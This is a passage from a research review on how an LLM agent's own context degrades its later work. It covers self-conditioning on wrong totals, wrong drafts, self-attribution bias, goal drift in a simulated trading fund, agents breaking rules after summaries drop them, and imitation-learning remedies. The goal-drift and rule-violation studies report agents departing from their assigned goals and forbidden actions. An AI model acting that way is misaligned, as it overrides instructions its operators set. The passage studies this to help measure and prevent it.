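Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that needs almost no skill. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total that starts at zero. Each turn supplies the words to look up and the dictionary stays in the model's context, so the model needs neither a plan nor outside knowledge.

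A turn counts as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model reported 40 when the true total was 43, and the next word is worth 7, then 47 is correct. One slip therefore makes only one turn incorrect, unlike in Kääriäinen's string of digits, and a constant error rate would give constant turn accuracy.

Turn accuracy fell as the run went on. The main test used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They received one word per turn and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

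The decline could have come from the length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen proportion of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any drop since turn 1 must come from length. Any further drop as the proportion of errors rises must come from the errors, because the length has not changed. They found both effects and named the effect of the errors self-conditioning. The planted errors did not make the next sum harder, since adding 7 to 40 is no harder than adding 7 to 43.

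Larger models were less affected by length but no less affected by errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as increasing with size, though a model that starts near 100% also has more accuracy to lose. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same ability lets a model learn a task from a few correct examples in its prompt. The effect resembles the feedback in Spencer and colleagues' braking-car example, except that the model repeats a rate of error rather than a particular action.

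A small calculation shows how such an effect could feed on itself. Suppose that a model errs at rate a when its history is clean, and that the rate rises by b times the share of earlier answers that were wrong. When the model runs on its own answers, its error rate e settles where e = a + be, which gives

e = a / (1 − b)

With a = 0.02 and b = 0.5, self-conditioning doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%. With b = 0.9, the rate rises tenfold, from 2% to 20%. These values are invented, and real models may not respond linearly. But the formula shows why accuracy after a history full of planted errors doesn't predict accuracy in use, because a model that rarely errs will seldom produce such a history.

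### Remedies for self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer but in later turns sees only the answers, not the reasoning. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors they planted, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for completing tasks, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The models may also treat each turn more independently because they can't see their earlier reasoning. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

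Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not stop its accuracy from falling as the proportion of errors rose. The same decline occurred when the planted answers came with reasoning generated to match them.

Another remedy is to delete old turns. When Gemma 3 12B could see only a sliding window of the most recent turns, it kept going for longer, and smaller windows worked better. However, a smaller window both removes errors and shortens the context, so the trial does not show which change helped. Deleting turns also suits a running sum unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total from its past. With a short window, the billing agent would forget which files it had edited. Hiding old tool outputs, as Lindenbauer and colleagues did, would not remove the errors that matter here, because those errors are in the agent's own text.

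In the third trial, the model had to check its previous total at every turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before continuing. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the long checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode barely improved. They often failed at the check, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors while recalculating.

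To estimate how common self-conditioning is in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for descriptions of an agent repeating its earlier mistakes until the run failed. They found this pattern in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop). These figures are only weak evidence that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones. An agent that misunderstood the request from the start, for example, might repeat a search even with a clean history. Nobody reran these cases with the earlier errors removed, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a step in such a task was correct is often subjective.

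### Wrong drafts on harder problems

Unlike a wrong total, a failed solution to a mathematics problem contains an argument that a model can follow. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two failed solutions, told them to check each one, and then asked for a new answer. They tested 11 models on eight tasks, including four mathematics competitions, science and general-knowledge questions, code reasoning and a number puzzle. Because of cost, they ran the proprietary models only on the mathematics competitions.

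The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that these models had solved at least twice and failed at least twice, which ruled out problems that were trivial or hopeless. Each tested model then produced 16 answers per problem. Accuracy on the 13 problems that remained from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was as follows:

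| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

Cheng and colleagues put the usual loss at 10 to 20 percentage points, though several open models lost more. On general-knowledge questions, for example, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 70.6% to 40.5% with one wrong draft and to 22.0% with two.

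The evidence for the proprietary models is thinner. GPT-5's loss of 5.8 points in the table is 12 answers out of 208, and on the 2024 problems from another competition, HMMT, it scored slightly higher with one wrong draft than with none. We can fairly conclude that these models resist bad drafts much better, but not that they are immune.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out what the models took from the drafts. In this game, the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. An expression like this can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the forks. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. If the draft was (8 − 7) × 8 × 4, which makes 32, and the new attempt is (8 − 7)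 × 8 + 4, which makes 12, the distance is 1 because one operation has changed. Answers that models wrote after reading a wrong draft were markedly closer to that draft than answers they wrote without one. The new attempts kept part of the failed structure, so the models were not simply distracted by the extra text.

Even when the prompt said the draft was wrong and warned against copying it, accuracy stayed well below the level without a draft on every benchmark except the general-knowledge one, and solutions to the Game of 24 still resembled the draft. Cheng and colleagues also examined the runs in which the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these runs, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes exceeded their score without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still solved only 28.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 51.9% without a draft. The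 two percentages don't cover quite the same mix of problems, because a model may find some drafts easier to reject than others.

When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous attempt, its accuracy declined from round to round, while taking a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

In one partial repair, the model writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, then uses it to keep only the draft's useful steps. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the 2025 HMMT problems from 20.5% to 45.8%, still below the 58.6% it scored without a draft. Cheng and colleagues also trained the same model to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but its score on the 2025 problems rose by only two points, and it became worse at using correct drafts.

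### Why reasoning protected models from wrong totals but not from wrong drafts

The model family can't explain the difference, because Qwen3 reasoning models appear in both experiments. They ignored a hundred turns of wrong totals but lost 24 points on the 2025 AIME problems after one bad draft.

A likelier explanation is how closely the models looked at the errors. In the running sum, their reasoning skipped the earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told the models to check every draft. Removing that instruction affected models differently. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the 2025 HMMT problems after a wrong draft rose from 20.5% to 42.3%, but Nemotron-32B's accuracy on science questions fell from 49.4% to 39.4%.

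The errors also differed in how much a model could reuse. A wrong integer in the running sum offers nothing, while the drafts came from strong models and contained plausible steps, some of them correct. In the running sum the next step is always clear, but on a hard problem a model that rejects a draft may have no better approach and so return to a version of the one it just read.

Agents produce errors of both kinds. A long log of failed commands is more like the list of wrong totals, and a reasoning model may well ignore it. The billing agent's note that dates are month-first is more like a draft, because it gives a reason for the next edit. Reasoning models may therefore still be vulnerable to the mistakes that most influence their later work. Neither experiment involved an environment that the errors could damage, so both isolate the effect of errors that the model reads in its context.

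### Whether it matters who wrote the error

The wrong totals were artificial, although they appeared where the model's own answers would have been. The wrong drafts came from a group of models that only sometimes included the one being tested. Both experiments show that erroneous content lowers accuracy, but not that a model's own errors do more harm than identical errors from elsewhere. GPT-OSS-20B did read its own errors when it revised its own attempts, but no comparison presented the same attempts as another author's work. If authorship makes no difference, a colleague's mistaken note would mislead the billing agent as badly as its own.

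Some experiments from 2026 vary the apparent author of a claim. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's reasoning and asked the agent to check its work. In other runs, they also added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the agent's memory. They counted how often the agent explicitly named and rejected the claim, in 12 combinations of model and subject with 30 cases each. In 10 of the 12, adding a copy under at least one of these labels raised the rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. In arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the agent's reasoning, but rejected it in 86.7% of cases when a copy also appeared as a memory entry.

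Part of the gain may come from showing the claim twice, because the comparison runs showed it only once. In a follow-up with one model, Chen and colleagues attributed the improvement partly to the visible boundary around the claim and partly to the role label. The gains were smaller for the two reasoning models. One already rejected the claim in 76.7% of cases without a copy and did not improve significantly, while the other improved only with the memory label. The label changed what agents reported more than what they concluded. It did not make their final answers more accurate, because they often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error.

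In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own work, rather than errors that an experimenter had planted in their reasoning. A model wrote a software patch and then rated it, either in the same conversation or in a new one where a user presented the patch. In a new conversation, the ratings separated patches that passed their tests from patches that failed with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the original conversation, AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a later turn and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. The models were more lenient in the original conversation, mostly toward bad patches.

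Not all ten models in the study showed the effect in every setting. It was strongest when the model had written the work itself, and weak or absent when another model or a person had written it. Giving models a larger reasoning budget did not reliably reduce the effect. Telling a model that it was the author made little difference by itself.

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found that telling a model it wrote an answer has little effect on how it treats that answer. They gave models prompts that were identical except for one line, which attributed a proposed answer to either the model itself or another assistant. Across 40 model versions, answers attributed to the model itself scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale. In a matched test of correction, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Because every version scored perfectly, this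 test could not show a difference between the labels, and harder questions might still reveal one.

Models are therefore less critical of their own work, at least when they can see from the conversation that they wrote it. This makes an agent's own mistakes more likely to stay in its context. But these experiments measured ratings and did not test whether an agent's next step is worse after its own error than after the same error from someone else, so they don't show whether self-conditioning depends on authorship.

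### Goal drift in a simulated trading firm

An agent's record can also change which goal it pursues. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models in charge of a fictional investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Profitable stocks had high emissions and clean stocks had low profits, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following. An agent that put 80% of its budget into stocks that matched its assigned goal in a neutral run, and 60% in a test run, would have a goal drift score of 0.2.

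In some runs, agents spent 30 trading quarters reading simulated news and stakeholder emails supporting the opposite goal. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. A more emphatic prompt to pursue only the assigned goal greatly reduced drift in every model.

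Other runs tested the effect of the agent's own history. The agent had to pursue profits for 2 to 64 quarters as a step towards its real goal of low emissions, and then switch to that goal. Drift after the switch generally increased with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without hostile messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after 64 quarters and under pressure, it often failed to sell the ones it already held, with an average score of 0.72 on this measure. The earlier purchases had followed the prompt, so an agent's history can contribute to drift even when its past actions were correct.

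To find the cause, Arike and colleagues changed one part of the situation at a time:

- They replaced the first phase with one repeated token, so that the context was equally long but contained no record of trading. Drift was much lower in almost every case.
- They replaced the agent's side of the first phase with random text and kept the user's messages. Drift increased with the number of meaningless replies in the context, as it would if agents imitate whatever replies they find there.
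- They deleted the record but kept the portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase.
- They let GPT-4o mini continue from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than after its own record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Deleting the record while keeping the portfolio comes closest to separating the effects of the context from those of the outside world. In this experiment, the damage came from the text rather than the unsuitable stocks. The result with random text is weaker evidence for imitation, because an agent whose context is full of gibberish may fail to call its tools for other reasons. Arike and colleagues call this result only suggestive.

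### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models largely pass the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise profits. All the newer models kept to that goal through 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did not.

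The newer models then took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. The system prompt had not changed, and each new model had ten quarters to recover. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without reasoning mostly continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had first pursued low emissions for 32 quarters and then failed to switch fully to profits. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks, even though the prompt required them to use the whole budget.

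The successors inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript, so this test, unlike the one that emptied the context, doesn't separate the two routes. Some of the apparent drift also came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when told explicitly that existing holdings were part of the budget. All the takeovers under pressure continued a single GPT-4o mini run, which may have been unusually misleading.

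For the successor, the first 30 quarters are external novelty, because any policy in its place would have received the same transcript. Any further bad purchases are self-induced, since a policy that followed the system prompt would not have made them. If we treat the sequence of models as one agent, all the drift is self-induced.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model create its own history by maximising profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

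The trading results do not fully transfer to other tasks. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to rank insured patients above uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. When models took over a queue from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B continued to deviate noticeably from the assigned ranking. Sorting a queue involves fewer tools and choices than trading, and an agent can correct the whole order in one step.

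### Changes in stated beliefs and choices

Agents also read material that nobody wrote to influence them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. They use "belief" to mean an observable answer, such as whether the model supports gun control. They also measured behaviour by giving each model a task in which every tool implied a position and recording which tool it chose.

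After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and 40.6% of its choices. Claude 4 Sonnet changed only 24.9% of its stated beliefs but 40.0% of its choices, so the change in a model's stated beliefs doesn't reliably indicate how much its choices will change. When the other model used a deliberate persuasion technique, GPT-5 changed up to 72.7% of its stated beliefs. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on.

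Reading had smaller effects. The models read political works of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated beliefs, the most of any model, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. In a separate test, the models searched for material and took notes themselves, which is closer to how an agent fills its own context. Their stated beliefs changed by only 1.7% to 10.8%, but their choices changed by 8.1% to 24.7%.

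Small changes are hard to interpret, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Satla and Nagaraj found that GPT-4o changed 4 of its 50 answers to reasoning questions when they repeated the same prompt. A model may also be reasonable to change its position after reading a good argument. In the debates, each model's context contained both its own arguments and its opponent's, so the results do not show whose arguments changed its position. These experiments establish that accumulated text can change later choices even when it contains no errors, but they are weaker evidence that the agent's own output is responsible.

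### Rules that disappear when the context is summarised

In all these experiments, the agent goes wrong because of something in its context, but an agent can also go wrong because something has been lost from its context. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests whether agents still follow rules after a harness summarises their history. In a typical case, someone tells the agent early in a session never to email people outside the company. After a lot of ordinary work, the agent gets a request that would break this rule. A program then checks the agent's final tool call to see whether the agent broke the rule.

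Seven models went through nine such scenarios in 1,323 runs. None broke a rule that was still in the context. After one round of summarising, they broke the rules in 30% of runs overall. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When nobody had stated a rule, the models took the same actions in 47% of runs overall.

The summaries account for most of this. Agents broke the rule in 38% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary kept it. In a further test, GLM-5.1 never broke the rules while it could read the full history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without it, and never after the rule was put back into the same summary.

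Chen then let one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs for each pair. The share of runs in which the agent broke the rule was as follows:

| Author of the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came from its own summaries, since it broke the rules in about half the runs when another model wrote the summaries. Chen's conclusion that the result depends on the summariser and not on the agent is a little too strong, because when DeepSeek wrote the summaries, the rate of rule-breaking still ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted.

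Summarising raised violations of company rules, such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as keeping customers' personal data private, by only 6. A model may refuse to disclose a customer's social security number without any reminder, but it can't apply a company's spending limit unless the limit is in its context. As the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15, the share that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Repeated summarising also increased violations, and after four rounds, agents broke the rules in 78% of runs.

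This shift is self-induced under the counterfactual definition if we count the summariser as part of the agent, because the rule would still be in the agent's input if the summariser had kept it. The input need not look unusual, though, because a summary without the rule resembles the record of a session in which nobody stated one.

As a remedy, Chen tested storing the rules separately and reinserting them word for word after every summary. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in all seven models. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions. The method works only for rules that the harness can identify and quote, and it would also preserve a mistaken rule. If the billing agent's note about month-first dates got onto the protected list, the harness would reinsert it after every summary.

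## Training trials: teaching agents on the states they reach themselves

If an agent fails because its own actions lead to situations missing from its training data, adding those situations should help more than adding an equal amount of expert demonstrations. Researchers have tested this mostly on coding and simple text-based tasks, where a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

If training agents on states they reach themselves improves their performance, that would be consistent with the shift explanation but wouldn't prove it. Data that begins with a weaker model's mistakes is also more varied than expert demonstrations, and it teaches recovery, which may be useful regardless of where the mistakes came from. The usual training settings may also suit one kind of data better than the other. A failure to find an improvement would be ambiguous too, because an expert may give poor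 advice when it has to continue from another model's mistakes. The cleanest comparison would keep the tasks, teacher and training method fixed and change only the source of the history before each training example.

### Expert corrections partway through a run

DAgger asks an expert for the right action in each state the learner reaches, but no unit test can check a single action in isolation. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, therefore let the expert finish the job:

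1. A student model starts repairing a bug and works for a random number of turns, up to 30.
2. An expert model takes over. The harness reformats the history for the expert but doesn't reveal that another model wrote it.
3. The expert continues to the end, and unit tests check the resulting patch.
4. The researchers discard failed runs, and runs that the student finished before the switch.
5. They train the student to predict the expert's turns. The student's own turns stay in the context but are masked, meaning that they don't count towards the training loss.

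In one such run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert found it, then wrote and tested a patch.

Lauffer and colleagues tested their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They report relative gains over ordinary expert demonstrations of 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The 32B student solved 31.2% of the problems before this training. After training on 2,000 complete runs by its expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved about 34.4%. After training on 961 of those runs and 961 corrections, it solved 39.0%, or 23 more problems. The best mixture, 2,000 expert runs and 961 corrections, gave 40.0%, compared with 36.0% for 3,000 expert runs. The best 7B model solved 20.8%. If the 14% gain refers to that model, expert demonstrations alone gave about 18%.

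The amount of data can't explain the 32B result, because the mixture contained slightly fewer runs and the student learned from only part of each correction. Chance might explain some of it, because each score has a standard error of about two percentage points on 500 problems and there is only one score per mixture.

If distribution shift is the problem, training on later handovers should help more, because the student has had longer to go off course. Lauffer and colleagues grouped the corrections by the turn at which the handover happened and trained on equal numbers from each group. The model solved 31.0% of problems after training on handovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The scores rise in the predicted order, but the highest and lowest differ by only eight problems.

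### Why a model's own successes can make it worse

Training on the student's own successful runs did little for the 7B student and severely lowered the 32B student's score, even though those runs contain the states the student reaches and end in a working patch. Removing the mask, so that the 32B student also learned from its own turns within the corrections, reduced its score from 40.0% to 31.8%, barely above its starting score. The contexts were the same with and without the mask, so the benefit depended on pairing the student's situations with the expert's actions.

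Repetitive loops are part of the explanation. The students sometimes read a file in small pieces for dozens of turns or kept repeating the same command. Some problems were so easy that a looping agent still solved them, so its run passed the tests and entered the training data, where its many near-identical actions had a large effect. Lauffer and colleagues removed any run with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. The filter removed only 3.6% of the runs in the 32B experiment and 8.5% in the 7B experiment, but without it the 32B model scored 36.4% instead of 40.0%. On SWE-bench Lite, a related set of problems, the 7B model trained without the filter scored 11%, down from 13.3% before training.

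Loops can't be the whole explanation, because the 32B student got worse when trained on its own successful runs even with the filter. A run that passes its tests may still contain many poor steps, and imitation reinforces all of them.

It is also unclear whether corrections work by breaking loops. GPT-5 classified the failed runs. Among those that ended without a patch, it attributed 58.0% to loops before the extra training, 50.0% after training on 3,000 expert runs, and 53.7% after training on the best mixture.

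### Measuring how far student and expert diverge

Lauffer and colleagues also measured the shift directly. They took two students that had learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs by behaviour cloning, and ran each student and the expert 50 times on ten problems. At every turn, an embedding model converted the whole history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. The researchers grouped these lists in tens, fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each group, and computed the Fréchet distance between student and expert groups. For two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, its square is

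‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the centres are, and the second how differently the two groups spread around them.

The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Groups of the expert's own runs stayed close to one another throughout, so the length of the histories does not by itself explain the divergence. All the models started from the same problems and nobody interfered with the environment, so the divergence is self-induced, with the expert as the reference policy.

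The measurement doesn't show that the divergence did harm. A student would also move away from the expert if it fixed a bug by an equally good method or merely worded its reasoning differently. Each history includes all earlier turns, so an early difference in style continues to affect later distances. Ten samples are also too few to show much about how a distribution spreads in 4,096 dimensions.

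### DAgger with a language model as the expert

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm, using the version in which the expert takes some turns, chosen at random. The expert is a larger teacher model, and its share of the turns falls towards zero over successive rounds. The student trains on what the teacher would have done at each turn, whichever model acted.

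The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30B coding model. The researchers compared several ways of training the students, including one where the student acts first and the teacher completes the run, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method. The table shows the share of problems solved among the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that worked in the researchers' software.

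| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary expert demonstrations. They also taught the 4B student to finish, raising the share of runs in which it submitted a patch from 52.1% to 97.6%. DAgger added 4.4 percentage points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger, or about 20 and 30 problems.

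The reinforcement-learning result is not a fair comparison, because that method trained on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty while the others drew on 2,338. The researchers chose the subset because the algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and learns nothing when all of them succeed or all fail. Weak students scored low with this setup, but a test on equal data would be needed to tell whether imitation beats reinforcement learning.

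More expert data eventually stopped helping. On 100 of the test problems, the 4B student's score peaked at 20% when it trained on teacher runs, then slipped to 19%, while with DAgger it kept rising to 26%. Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how much the student's next-token probabilities differed from the teacher's in contexts the student had reached. With teacher runs alone, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. We would expect this rise if the student kept improving in the teacher's situations while its own actions increasingly led it into different ones.

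### Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, and a score determines which of its actions become more likely. On-policy distillation also lets the student act, but a teacher then grades every token the student wrote. The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in a context c is the average, over tokens a drawn from the student, of

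log π_student(a | c) − log π_teacher(a | c)

The loss is high when the student puts high probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The student generated the contexts, so they include its errors.

Both methods change the reference distribution. After an agent has misread dates in thousands of training runs, that distribution includes contexts with false notes about dates. The agent may still handle these contexts badly, particularly if it rarely recovered from the error and earned a reward during reinforcement learning.

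Developers now use on-policy distillation in much larger models than those in the controlled trials. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as examples, while Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 instead learned from recorded teacher runs. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a coding agent, four frozen experts, including a specialist in long coding and cybersecurity tasks, grade the student's runs. These models are weak evidence about distribution shift because developers also use the method to combine separately trained abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes merging an expert trained for agent work with another trained for safety and conversation.

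Rewarding individual steps raises a further difficulty. Kim, In and colleagues (2026, *PAIR*) trained simple classifiers to predict from a 7B model's internal activations whether a step was correct. They tested the classifiers on histories containing errors, choosing correct steps that contradicted the history and wrong steps that were consistent with it. The classifiers that read the model's hidden states performed at chance or worse because they favoured steps that fitted the faulty history. Using such a classifier as a reward would train the agent to persist in its mistakes.

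### When the teacher is in unfamiliar territory too

A student's confused history is external novelty for the teacher. *O²PD* (2026) tests the effect on mathematics problems. Working alone, a 4B teacher solved 85.8% and a 1.7B student solved 73.8%. When the teacher completed solutions the student had begun, its accuracy fell as the student's part grew longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates good beginnings from bad ones and reports that the teacher does markedly worse when it continues an incorrect attempt.

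Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, express the resulting trade-off as a bound. The ideal objective would train the student with perfect advice on the histories it actually reaches. With equal weight on every step, the practical objective differs from the ideal one by at most

Σₜ [2B · TV(dₜ, ρₜ) + E(εₜ)]

Here dₜ is the distribution of histories the student reaches at step t, and ρₜ is the distribution used in training. TV is the total-variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. B is the largest possible loss under perfect advice, and E(εₜ) is the error from using the teacher's advice instead of perfect advice, averaged over the training histories. Training only on the student's histories removes the first term but may increase the second, while training only on the teacher's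 histories does the reverse.

One remedy is to let the teacher take some turns. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, began with the teacher taking every turn and reduced its share to zero over the first 80% of training. On three text-based environments, this raised a 1.7B student's average success rate from 16.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation to 19.9%. Keeping the teacher's share constant did not work. As that share rose from a quarter to three quarters, the student earned more partial credit, but its rate of complete success fell from 16.1% to 14.8%. The researchers attribute this to the student never spending long enough in situations it had reached itself to learn to recover unaided.

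*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) describes preparing the teacher instead. Before distillation, reinforcement learning trains the teacher to start from the student's partial answers and reach correct ones.

In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that in ALFWorld's household tasks, the student and teacher often disagreed less in failed runs than in successful ones, especially late in the run. They attribute this to loops, since after ten identical commands both models predict an eleventh. If the context fixes a share λ of the next-token probability in this way, the measured divergence is at most 1 − λ times the disagreement over the rest. With λ = 0.9, the measurement misses at least nine tenths of that disagreement. This weakens the evidence from the divergence measurements in the DAgger trial, because a student that looped more would also appear to match its teacher better.

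### A stronger baseline

The best evidence against a large benefit comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested expert-data training more carefully. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and used only the teacher's successful runs. With these changes, on-policy distillation's lead in four published comparisons fell from 5.5–34.3 points to 0.1–2.8 points.

Their main study also contains the comparison closest to the ideal one. In both versions, the student writes a response and the teacher grades it. In the live version, the student's actions run in the environment and produce the next observation. In the recorded version, the history always comes from a recorded teacher run, so the student's mistakes never carry over to the next turn. On three agent environments, students trained with live histories recovered between 95.9% and 99.3% of the improvement their teachers had made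 over the starting model. With recorded histories, they recovered between 94.8% and 97.8%. Live histories did better for all four models, but by only 0.5 to 2.5 points, which is close to the variation between training runs.

These students started from the same model as their teachers, which may have kept them from straying far. In a separate test, a 1.7B student learned from 8B teachers. Training on recorded teacher runs recovered 99.3% of the teachers' improvement on the agent tasks, while on-policy distillation recovered only 73.3%. However, the student trained on recorded runs lost 14.8 points on unrelated benchmarks, compared with 3.3 for the student trained with on-policy distillation.

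This criticism applies only partly to the coding trials. Both already compared their methods with training on successful expert runs only, and a coding run can last 80 turns, so errors have more room to accumulate than in these environments. Tuning remains a concern. Li, Qiang and colleagues gave DAgger and its rivals the same optimisation budget, and Xie and colleagues found that changing the learning rate alone could shift the validation score of a model trained on expert data by up to 11.3 points, which is more than DAgger's whole advantage. However, DAgger uses the same kind of loss as ordinary imitation, so it may need similar settings. The trials therefore suggest that training on the student's own states helps modestly in long coding tasks, but they don't establish that missing coverage causes most failures.

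### Situations that training still leaves out

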